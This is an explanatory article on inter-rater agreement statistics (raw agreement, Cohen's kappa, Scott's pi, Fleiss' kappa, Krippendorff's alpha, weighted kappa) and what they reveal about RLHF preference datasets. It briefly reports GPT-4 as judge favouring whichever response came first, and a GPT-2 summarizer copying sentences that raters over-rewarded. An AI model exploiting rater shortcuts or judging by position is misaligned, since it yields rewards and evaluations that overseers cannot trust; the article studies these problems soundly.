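# Inter-rater agreement statistics and what they reveal about preference datasets

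## What is a preference label, and what counts as agreement?

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who independently judge the same items give the same answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers that match. Other measures, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, correct for the agreement that guessing alone would produce. They come from fields such as psychology and content analysis, where researchers needed to know whether a diagnosis or a category depended on who assigned it.

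A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more AI responses and a record of which response a person judged better. That record is called a comparison label, and the person is called a rater. AI developers use comparison labels to train language models and to decide which of several models is best, so it matters whether a different rater would have chosen differently.

### From the rater's screen to the assistant

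*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) examines whether AI models can stand in for human raters. One of its prompts is a request for the norms of business etiquette in Japan. Response A lists seven points, including bowing, dark suits and learning a few phrases of Japanese. Response B also lists seven, but it leaves out clothing and language, covers formal meetings and indirect communication, and recommends a handshake with the bow. A sensible person could pick either response, and the language model GPT-4, acting as judge, picked whichever came first.

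After a human rater picks the better of two responses, the dataset stores the prompt, both responses and the choice. Developers usually use this data to train an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and a designer has to write the formula for that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which there is no obvious formula. People who cannot write the formula can still recognize good behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. With about an hour of such feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

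Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general-purpose language model and produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Their team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. Raters then ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each response a single score, higher for responses that raters preferred. The assistant then answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Raters therefore never see most of the text that their labels shape, and the reward model applies whatever it learned from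 them, whether good judgment or bad habits, without their review.

### Label formats

The simplest format is a binary choice between A and B. Many interfaces add a tie label for when neither response is better. Christiano and colleagues also let raters mark two clips as "equally good", which they recorded as half a vote for each clip, or "unable to compare", which removed the pair from the data.

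How often raters use a tie label depends partly on the on-screen instructions. MT-Bench raters saw an instruction to use the tie button sparingly, while InstructGPT raters saw one encouraging ties between responses of similar quality. Tie use also depends on individual habit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, some raters never declared a tie and one did so in 25.7% of comparisons.

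On a strength scale, raters mark how much better the preferred response is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, used five steps with "about the same" in the middle. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Nvidia with more than 40,000 labeled pairs, whose scale runs from −3 to 3 and has no zero. The final label can still be a tie, because it is the rounded average of three raters' scores, and mild preferences in opposite directions can round to zero. Other developers collect strength ratings and then discard them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic left out every comparison at the weakest strength and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight.

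A rater can also rank several responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, including ties. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties before training. Ranking produces many comparisons with little effort, but they are not independent, because misreading one of nine responses can corrupt eight of the 36 comparisons.

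Finally, a rater may score each response separately, and the researcher then subtracts one score from the other to get a comparison. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes a variant that pairs the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Subtraction cancels a rater's general harshness, which is useful because raters' average scores in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. But if a rater gives both responses a 4, subtraction cannot show which one they preferred. In the same study, individual raters' rankings were also closer to the group's when they made direct comparisons (rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923) than when they gave separate scores (0.714 to 0.870).

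### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label to the same pair of responses. This definition leaves a good deal of room for choice. Suppose ten people label one pair of responses: five choose A, three choose B and two choose the tie label. Ten people form 45 pairs of raters. Ten of those pairs agree on A, three on B and one on the tie, so raw agreement is 14 out of 45. An analyst who ignores ties, or who compares each rater with the most common label, gets a different figure.

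| Comparison | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Rater with rater | 14 of 45 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Rater with most common label | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

All four percentages describe the same ten labels.

The bottom row is higher because a majority smooths out individual quirks, and because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of AI judges often compare the AI's agreement with a pooled human label to individual humans' agreement with one another, which favors the AI. They instead hold out one human at a time and score that person against the pooled label of the others. By this measure, the AI judges that the original studies had rated best fell below the human baseline overall on three software-engineering benchmarks.

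Third, a study can compare a rater's labels with those of the researcher who wrote the instructions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) assessed its raters by comparing each rater's preferred summary with the researchers' own preference. The resulting agreement figure mostly measures how well raters have learned the researchers' standard. Two raters who share a taste that the researchers do not could agree with each other constantly and still score badly.

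The effect of ties is just as large in real data as in the toy example. In MT-Bench, 58 raters, mostly graduate students, judged answers to 80 two-turn questions. On the first turn, two randomly drawn raters agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. Part of the rise comes from having fewer options, since uniform guessing would give 33% agreement with three options and 50% with two. But excluding ties also reduced the number of votes from 721 to 479 and left an easier sample, because the removed votes came from comparisons where at least one rater saw little difference between the answers.

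Researchers also decide, sometimes without much thought, how hard the pairs are to compare. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their own team agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but those judgments were no longer independent. A dataset built from closely matched models will show lower agreement than one that compares a strong model with a weak one, even if the same people label both with equal care.

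Filtering can affect measured agreement more than any of this. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair of responses, kept the three that agreed most, and excluded pairs where those three differed by more than two steps. If five raters give −3, −1, 1, 1 and 2, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs of raters favor the same response. The filter keeps 1, 1 and 2, so all three remaining raters agree on which response is better. The dataset's weighted kappa of 0.89, a chance-corrected figure for ordered scales, was calculated after this filtering. It is a fair description of the published data but gives little indication of how often two raters would agree without filtering.

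### Preference probability and the Bradley-Terry model

These percentages depend on the preference probability p, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers response A to response B. This probability is a property of the pair of responses, not of any particular panel. If p is 0.95, nearly any two raters will agree. If p is close to one half, the pair is a near-tie, and independent raters won't agree much more often than coin flips would, however careful they are.

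Reward models need a link between p and the single number that they assign to each response. They nearly always take it from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give response A a quality score s_A and response B a score s_B. The model then sets

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change p. Equal scores give p = 0.50. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way on another scale. One point of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points, according to the conversion that Bai and colleagues give.

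In training, the reward model's penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A. A model that predicts 0.95 gets a small penalty on those 70 labels but a large one on the other 30, for an average of 0.93. Predicting 0.70 gives the lowest possible average, 0.61, and corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two responses' scores. The split in the votes therefore determines how large the gap should be. But developers seldom have 100 labels for a pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one, to get through more comparisons, so the reward model has to infer the split from other pairs that look similar.

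The formula also implies that raters stop making mistakes once the gap is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

The value of p also does not show where the split comes from. A value of 0.7 fits a population in which 70% of people always prefer A, and it fits one in which everyone chooses A 70% of the time. Distinguishing the two requires repeat labels from the same people, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports. Ten participants returned after three days to judge 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers, and they chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% where they had said "slightly". The sample is small, but at least in this setting, a good part of the apparent disagreement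 between people could be inconsistency in each person's own choices.

### Agreement without an answer key

For some prompts, a program can check the label. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can verify the first letters but not whether the poem is good, and most comparison labels concern something closer to quality. Wang and colleagues mention the creativity, pace and plot of a story. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that one user may want the detailed answer that another finds too long. For subjective criteria, He and colleagues argue, a single true rating may not exist. Lambert also stresses that the winning response in a dataset is only better than its rival, and both may be wrong.

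Without an answer key, researchers cannot compute how many preference labels are correct. Often the only check available is whether other people gave the same labels. This measures reliability, which is whether another rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the same label. Reliability is separate from validity, which is whether the label measures what the researchers intended.

Labels can be reliable without being valid. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work. If two raters both skip the check, they can both prefer a response that cites an invented source, and their matching labels will raise the agreement statistic.

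Low agreement is harder to interpret. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe raters who each understand "helpful" differently, one as informative, another as emotionally supportive, another as practical. Each may be consistent and still disagree with the rest. Clearer instructions would fix that, but they would not resolve a real difference in values or help a rater who has no preference to report. In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That is an extreme case, and it involves scores instead of comparisons. Finding such cases requires repeated items, which the most widely used preference datasets lack.

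How much agreement to expect also depends on whose preference the label is supposed to record. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged pairs of answers to their own questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. If a stranger preferred the other answer, that would not show that the participant's label was wrong.

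## How are kappa and alpha calculated?

Two raters who pay no attention to the content will still agree some of the time. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a medical statistics text, gives an example with 100 subjects and a yes-or-no question. Observer A answers "No" for 80 subjects. Observer C answers "No" for all 100, which requires no examination of the subjects, and agrees with A on 80% of them. Observer D also answers "No" for 80 subjects, but D's answers are unrelated to A's, and the two still agree on 68% of subjects. In a preference study, a rater who always chose the left-hand response would agree on about half the pairs with a careful colleague who chose left and right equally often.

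### Agreement above chance

Kappa and alpha measure how far raters exceed this baseline. If $A_o$ is raw agreement and $A_e$ is chance agreement, then

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The numerator is the raters' agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. Observers C and D both score 0 against A.

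Raw agreement can be counted directly, but chance agreement has to be estimated because the raters were never observed labeling at random. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of the main coefficients, that each coefficient therefore needs a model of how the raters would label by chance alone. The coefficients differ mainly in that model.

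Suppose two raters label the same 100 pairs of responses:

| | Rater 2: left | Rater 2: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: left | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater 1: right | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.75.

The simplest model assumes that raters choose every option equally often, so with k options, chance agreement is 1/k. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed the resulting coefficient, S, in 1954. Here chance agreement is 0.50 and S is 0.25/0.50, or 0.50. A year later, William Scott pointed out that a researcher can raise S by adding options that nobody uses. If the interface had a tie button that neither rater ever pressed, chance agreement would fall to 1/3 and S would rise to 0.625, even though every label stayed the same.

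Scott's remedy was to estimate the chance distribution from the labels themselves. His coefficient, pi, pools both raters' labels and assumes that each rater draws at random from the pool. Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, keeps the raters separate and lets each one guess at their own rate. If $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of each rater's labels that fall on option k, the two chance terms are

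$$A_e^{\text{Scott}} = \sum_k \left(\frac{p_{1k} + p_{2k}}{2}\right)^2 \qquad A_e^{\text{Cohen}} = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

In the example, rater 1 chose left 55% of the time and rater 2 chose left 50% of the time. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.50. Pooling both raters' labels gives 105 left labels out of 200, or 52.5%. Scott's chance agreement is 0.525² + 0.475² = 0.50125, and pi is 0.499.

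Pi can never exceed kappa on the same data, and the gap grows with the difference in how often the raters choose each option. For example, two raters might agree on half of 100 comparisons, with one choosing left 80 times and the other 40. Chance agreement is then 0.44 by Cohen's method and 0.52 by Scott's, so kappa is 0.11 and pi is −0.04.

Statisticians have argued for decades about which answer is better. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that Cohen's method includes each rater's leanings in the baseline, so systematic disagreement, which is evidence of unreliability, can raise kappa. Artstein and Poesio think the choice depends on the question. They compare two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. The two won't agree often, so their advice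 is hard to reproduce, and pi reflects that. But when they do agree, their recommendation deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists, and kappa comes closer to capturing this.

For most preference datasets, this argument favors pooling. Researchers usually measure agreement on a small overlap set to learn about the rest of the data, which other raters labeled, so the leanings of the two people who happened to label the overlap set matter little. In practice the choice rarely makes much difference. Artstein and Poesio report that it took a lot of experimentation to produce an example in which the coefficients fell on opposite sides of 0.80, at 0.7995 and 0.8013.

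### Fleiss' kappa for several raters

Joseph Fleiss extended the pooled method to larger panels in 1971. His measure of agreement on one item, here a pair of responses, is the share of all possible pairs of raters who gave it the same label. Nørregaard and Derczynski (2022), in *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, write it as

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic} - 1)$$

where n is the number of raters and $n_{ic}$ is the number who gave item i the label c. For the earlier panel of ten raters, who split five, three and two, the formula gives (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 14 out of 45. Averaging $P_i$ over all items gives $A_o$. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared pooled label shares, exactly as in Scott's method, so with two raters Fleiss' kappa is also 0.499 in the running example.

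When three raters each choose between two responses, they either all agree or split two to one. In a split, one of the three pairs of raters still agrees. If the raters are unanimous on 60 of 100 comparisons and split on the other 40, raw agreement is 0.60 + 0.40/3 = 0.733, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.47 if both labels are used equally often. For the same data, one paper could report 60% agreement by counting unanimous comparisons, and another could report 73% by counting agreeing pairs of raters.

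Fleiss called his coefficient kappa although it extends Scott's pi, and the name has caused confusion ever since. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged computational linguists to adopt "the kappa statistic" from content analysis, the systematic classification of texts such as news articles. The pooled version caught on. A language-research paper that reports "kappa" without a formula may therefore mean either kappa or pi.

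### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff worked in content analysis and started from disagreement instead of agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. If every mismatch counts as one unit of disagreement, this is the earlier formula in another guise, since $D_o$ is $1 - A_o$ and $D_e$ is $1 - A_e$.

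Alpha differs slightly from pi because of how it handles the draw. Scott's calculation in effect takes a label from the pool, puts it back and draws again, so a label can match itself. Krippendorff draws the second label from those that remain. After one left label comes out of the running example's pool, 104 of the remaining 199 labels are left. Chance agreement drops from 0.50125 to 0.49874, and alpha comes to 0.501. For two raters, two options and no missing labels, there is a shortcut that needs only the number of mismatched pairs and the label totals:

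$$\alpha = 1 - (200 - 1) \times \frac{25}{105 \times 95} = 0.501$$

| Coefficient | Model of chance | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | All options equally likely | 0.5000 | 0.500 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own label shares | 0.5000 | 0.500 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | Pooled label shares | 0.5013 | 0.499 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled labels, drawn without replacement | 0.4987 | 0.501 |

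The adjustment equals (1 − pi) divided by the total number of labels, so it matters only in very small samples. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers judge ten items and agree on six. Pi is 0.048 and alpha is 0.095, twice as high, though both are close to zero.

Sampling error matters much more than any of these differences. If the 100 pairs in the running example are a random sample from a bigger dataset, an approximate 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.33 to 0.67. Labeling more pairs would do more to improve the estimate than choosing between 0.499 and 0.501.

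Alpha's practical advantages are that it works with any number of raters, allows missing labels, and lets the researcher choose how heavily to penalize each kind of disagreement.

### Converting raw agreement

When raters use two options about equally often, all these models put chance agreement close to one half. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{coefficient} \approx \frac{A_o - 0.5}{0.5} = 2A_o - 1$$

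Raw agreement of 73% becomes a kappa of about 0.46, and 63% becomes about 0.26, so a gap of 10 percentage points in raw agreement becomes a gap of 0.20 in kappa. Adding 1 to kappa and dividing by 2 converts it back to raw agreement. Even Gwet's AC1, whose chance term shrinks when one label dominates, gives only 0.501 in the running example.

With k evenly used options, the conversion is $(kA_o - 1)/(k - 1)$. If raters choose the best of four responses, this is

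$$\text{coefficient} \approx \frac{4A_o - 1}{3}$$

When raters choose among four responses, 63% agreement gives a chance-corrected score of about 0.51, nearly twice the score for a binary choice, because two people picking at random would match only a quarter of the time.

The simple conversion is inaccurate when raters can label a pair as a tie. It works reasonably well for MT-Bench's 81% agreement without ties, giving a coefficient of 0.62. For the 63% agreement with ties, it gives 0.26, which is too low because those raters had three options. If they had used all three equally, the coefficient would be 0.445. If ties had made up 10% of labels and each side 45%, it would be 0.37. Without knowing how often raters chose a tie, a reader can only guess where the coefficient falls between these values.

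Skewed labels break it in the other direction. Suppose raw agreement stays at 75% while one label becomes more common. Using pooled chance agreement:

| Share of the more common label | Chance agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.22 |

A mild skew in the labels lowers the coefficient only slightly, but when 80% of labels fall in one category, the coefficient is less than half of what the conversion predicts. Researchers disagree about whether the lower figure fairly reflects the raters' reliability or is an artifact. They can expect a fairly even split between left and right labels if they shuffle which response appears on the left, but not if the labels record which model won and one model is much stronger.

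The conversion also assumes that the percentage measures how often one rater agrees with another. Agreement with a majority label or with the researchers' own answer requires a different calculation.

### Weighted kappa for ordered scales

On a strength scale, ordinary kappa treats "slightly better" against "much better" as a complete disagreement, no different from a dispute about which response won. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version with partial credit. The researcher assigns a penalty $w_{ij}$ to each combination of labels, and the coefficient compares the average penalty the raters incurred with the average they would incur by chance:

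$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that rater 1 labeled i and rater 2 labeled j, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected if the raters labeled independently at their own rates. Quadratic weighting, a common choice, sets each penalty to the square of the number of steps between the labels. On a four-point scale, the penalties are 0, 1, 4 and 9.

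Imagine that the two raters from the running example had also recorded how strongly they preferred each response:

| Rater 1 | Rater 2: left, much | Left, slightly | Right, slightly | Right, much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, much | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, slightly | 8 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Right, slightly | 1 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Right, much | 0 | 1 | 7 | 10 |

The two raters still agree on the side in 75 of the 100 pairs. They give exactly the same label in 45, differ by one step in 50 and differ by two steps in 5. The average quadratic penalty is (50 × 1 + 5 × 4)/100 = 0.70. If their labels were paired at random, the average would be 2.08, because "much" on one side would often be paired with "much" on the other. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.70/2.08, or 0.66.

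| Treatment of the same 100 pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Four labels, exact matches only | 0.26 |
| Four labels, penalty equal to the number of steps | 0.47 |
| Side only | 0.50 |
| Four labels, quadratic penalty | 0.66 |

The labels are identical in all four rows, so the difference between 0.66 and 0.26 comes only from the penalty. A reader who saw those values in two separate papers might wrongly conclude that the first team had far better raters. The weighted kappa of 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference therefore cannot be compared with an unweighted kappa from a binary dataset, even ignoring the filtering that came before it.

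Real data can show gaps of a similar size. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers read newspaper articles about an election and rate the challenger's prospects on a four-step scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.48 when the steps were treated as unordered categories and 0.76 when they were treated as ranks. Most disagreements were by only one step, and these count for less when the steps are ranked.

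With preference data, quadratic weighting can penalize disagreements about strength as much as disagreements about which response is better. In the example above, 30 of the one-step disagreements are about strength alone and the other 20 are about which response is better, but each incurs a penalty of 1. If a developer discards the strength ratings and trains on the winners, only the 20 produce contradictory labels. Numbering the steps −2, −1, 1 and 2 widens the middle gap to 2 and so raises the penalty for slight disagreements about the winner to 4, but it lowers the coefficient only to 0.64. The side-only kappa of 0.50 is more useful to that developer.

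### What counts as a good value?

The most familiar scale for interpreting kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Below are their labels, together with the raw agreement that each band implies when raters use all the options equally:

| Kappa | Label | Raw agreement, two options | Raw agreement, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 50% | Below 25% |
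| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 50–60% | 25–40% |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 60–70% | 40–55% |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 70–80% | 55–70% |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 80–90% | 70–85% |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 90–100% | 85–100% |

Landis and Koch labeled ranges of kappa so that they could describe a single example consistently. In it, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, giving kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both labeled "fair". Landis and Koch call the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer no evidence that data in the "substantial" range are good enough for any particular use.

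Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. In content analysis, researchers commonly accept data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and reject anything lower. Researchers trace these thresholds to his 1980 textbook, and Carletta's paper introduced them to computational linguistics. Artstein and Poesio call deciding what level is adequate "little more than a black art". They note that the textbook's description of the lower boundary was "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 Krippendorff considered even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

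The running example's kappa of 0.50 is therefore "moderate" by one convention and grounds for rejecting the data by the other. A threshold also means little until the researcher has fixed the type of scale, because alpha depends on it. In Krippendorff's example with four observers, the same labels give an alpha of 0.743 if the values are treated as names, which is below 0.8, but 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

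Sampling error can also make it unclear whether alpha meets a threshold. Hayes and Krippendorff bootstrapped alpha for the election articles, recalculating it on 10,000 random resamples of the judgments. The 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated about a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80 and about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70. These estimates are more informative than a test of whether agreement exceeds chance, a result that Cohen called "trivial" in 1960. If two raters each gave 10,000 binary labels and agreed on 52% of them, they would easily pass such a test with a kappa of only 0.04.

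Neither convention came from work on preferences. The neurologists were trying to establish a fact about each patient. Content analysts classify texts according to written instructions, and Krippendorff recommends at least three coders who work independently from rules fixed in advance. In that setting, people serve as measuring instruments, so a disagreement means that someone made a mistake or that the instructions were unclear. But a rater who prefers the shorter of two good answers hasn't made a mistake. Content analysts also report their labels as findings, whereas developers use thousands of preference labels to train a reward model that won't reproduce every label exactly.

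When two labels are used equally often, an alpha of 0.667 requires raw agreement of about 83%, and an alpha of 0.8 requires 90%. The 65% to 80% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found among their own researchers corresponds to kappas of roughly 0.30 to 0.60, which are too low to accept under the content-analysis rule.

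## Do raters agree with the researchers who instruct them?

Preference datasets have no answer key, so some AI developers make a small one. Researchers label a sample of the pairs themselves and count how often raters make the same choices. They take high agreement as a sign that raters have understood the instructions and will apply them to the many thousands of pairs that no researcher reads.

When raters are checked against researchers, the rater counts as wrong in any disagreement, even if a second researcher would have sided with the rater. Readers therefore also need to know how often raters agree with one another and how often researchers do. Three early RLHF projects, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, published some or all of these figures, and their results differ widely.

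### Raters with a standard of their own

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on several writing tasks, including continuing a book passage in a positive and happy way and summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset. Raters working for Scale AI, a data-labeling company, picked the best of four responses to each query. Two of the researchers later labeled a sample of 100 queries that five raters had already answered.

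The figures in brackets are corrected for the 25% agreement expected by chance with four options:

| Who agrees with whom | Happy continuations | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
| Rater and researcher | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) |
| Two researchers | 62% (0.49) | 61% (0.48) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text describes the 38% and 46% in the top row as agreement between researchers and raters, which conflicts with the appendix, so they can't both be right. The appendix is probably more reliable because it has the full breakdown with error margins.

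Even the people who designed the tasks reached only about half of the possible agreement above chance. Ziegler and colleagues note that the four responses came from the same model and were often similar. A summary can also fail in several ways, and a rater choosing among four flawed ones must decide which flaw matters most. The researchers routinely labeled results themselves during the project, but felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing those numbers.

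In the TL;DR column, raters matched each other more often than they matched the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a standard that the researchers did not. The gap of 8 points is only about one and a half times its margin of error, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But the trained model's behavior supports the same explanation. It had learned to copy whole sentences from the post, which it did 71% of the time, yet raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters just checked whether a summary was copied, because this is a fast way to confirm that it is accurate.

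Copying did have an advantage in accuracy. The researchers judged 26 of 30 summaries by the copying model to be accurate, against 8 of 30 by a model trained on human-written summaries. The raters had good reason to reward copying, but they rewarded it too heavily.

Scale's quality control may have reinforced the raters' own standard. The company tested its freelancers on queries where several of its trusted raters had agreed, and removed those who did badly. It only occasionally compared labels with the researchers' own, and in small numbers. This test favors people who share the trusted raters' taste, whether or not the researchers share it.

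### Coaching raters to match

Much the same team tried again a year later with closer supervision. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for everyone else. New raters were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It then held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and fired the lowest performers as the project went on.

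Raters now chose between two summaries, and the agreement figures exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent. In the table, "baseline" means a model trained on human-written summaries but not yet on comparison labels. The margins are one standard error.

| Comparisons | Who agrees with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two baseline summaries | Rater and researcher | 77% ± 2 |
| Two baseline summaries | Two researchers | 73% ± 4 |
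| Two baseline summaries | Two raters | 69% ± 2 |
| Two baseline summaries | Majority of three or more raters, and researcher | 84% ± 3 |
| Training data | Rater and researcher | 73% ± 3 |
| Training data | Two raters | 72% |
| Final evaluation | Rater and researcher | 73% ± 3 |
| Final evaluation | Two raters | 73% ± 2 |

Agreement with researchers varied widely around the averages, from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Agreement among researchers varied with difficulty in much the same way. When both summaries came from the largest model trained on feedback, two raters agreed 60% of the time, plus or minus 6 points.

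Correcting for chance makes the two projects easier to compare. Agreement between researchers barely changed, from 0.48 on TL;DR in 2019 to 0.46 on baseline summaries in 2020, while agreement between researchers and raters rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The second project used different models and excluded indifferent answers, but those changes should have affected agreement between researchers too. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the raters. The figures don't show how much of it was due to what raters learned in training and how much to dismissing those who disagreed.

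### Why did raters match researchers better than researchers matched each other?

Oddly, raters agreed with researchers more often (77%) than researchers agreed with one another (73%). The difference may be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4.5 points. In their introduction, Stiennon and colleagues describe agreement between researchers and raters as "nearly as high as" agreement between researchers, which implies that researchers agreed with one another more often.

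A small research team could also produce this result. Suppose two researchers did all the labeling and agreed on 73 of 100 pairs. On the other 27, any rater who picks a summary must side with one of them. A rater who matched both researchers on the 73 would average 86.5% agreement with them, compared with the researchers' 73% agreement with each other.

Raters agreed with one another only 69% of the time on this kind of comparison. That weakens the more flattering explanation that training taught raters the team's shared standard while individual researchers kept their own quirks. Raters who had learned the same standard should have agreed more often.

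That objection can be made exact. For each pair, let u be the raters' preference probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so that u = 2p − 1, and let v be the same quantity for researchers. Two raters who judge independently agree with probability (1 + u²)/2, two researchers with probability (1 + v²)/2, and a rater and a researcher with probability (1 + uv)/2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of uv over all pairs cannot exceed the square root of the average of u² times the average of v². In terms of agreement rates, this gives

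$$2A_{\text{mixed}} - 1 \;\le\; \sqrt{(2A_{\text{raters}} - 1)(2A_{\text{researchers}} - 1)}$$

Raters agreed with one another 69% of the time and researchers 73%, so the two groups should agree with each other at most 71% of the time. For the two groups to agree 77% of the time, raters would have had to agree with one another at least 82% of the time.

The excess of 6 points is about twice its standard error, so sampling error could explain it but would rarely produce one that large. The limit also assumes that both groups are large. With only two researchers it rises to 76%, which removes most of the excess. The flattering explanation works only if the pairs that raters had in common were harder than the pairs that researchers labeled, so that 69% understates how well raters agreed. The figures support the modest conclusion that a trained rater predicted one researcher's choice about as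 well as another researcher did.

A similar pattern appears in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok. Six raters had an average kappa of 0.47 with one another. An independent expert, who relabeled 120 items without seeing their answers, had an average kappa of 0.65 with each of them. Because there was only one expert, disagreement among experts does not lower the limit on this agreement, which is roughly the square root of 0.47, or 0.69. The expert's average was close to that limit, so the raters seem to have shared a view close to the expert's, with considerable individual scatter around it.

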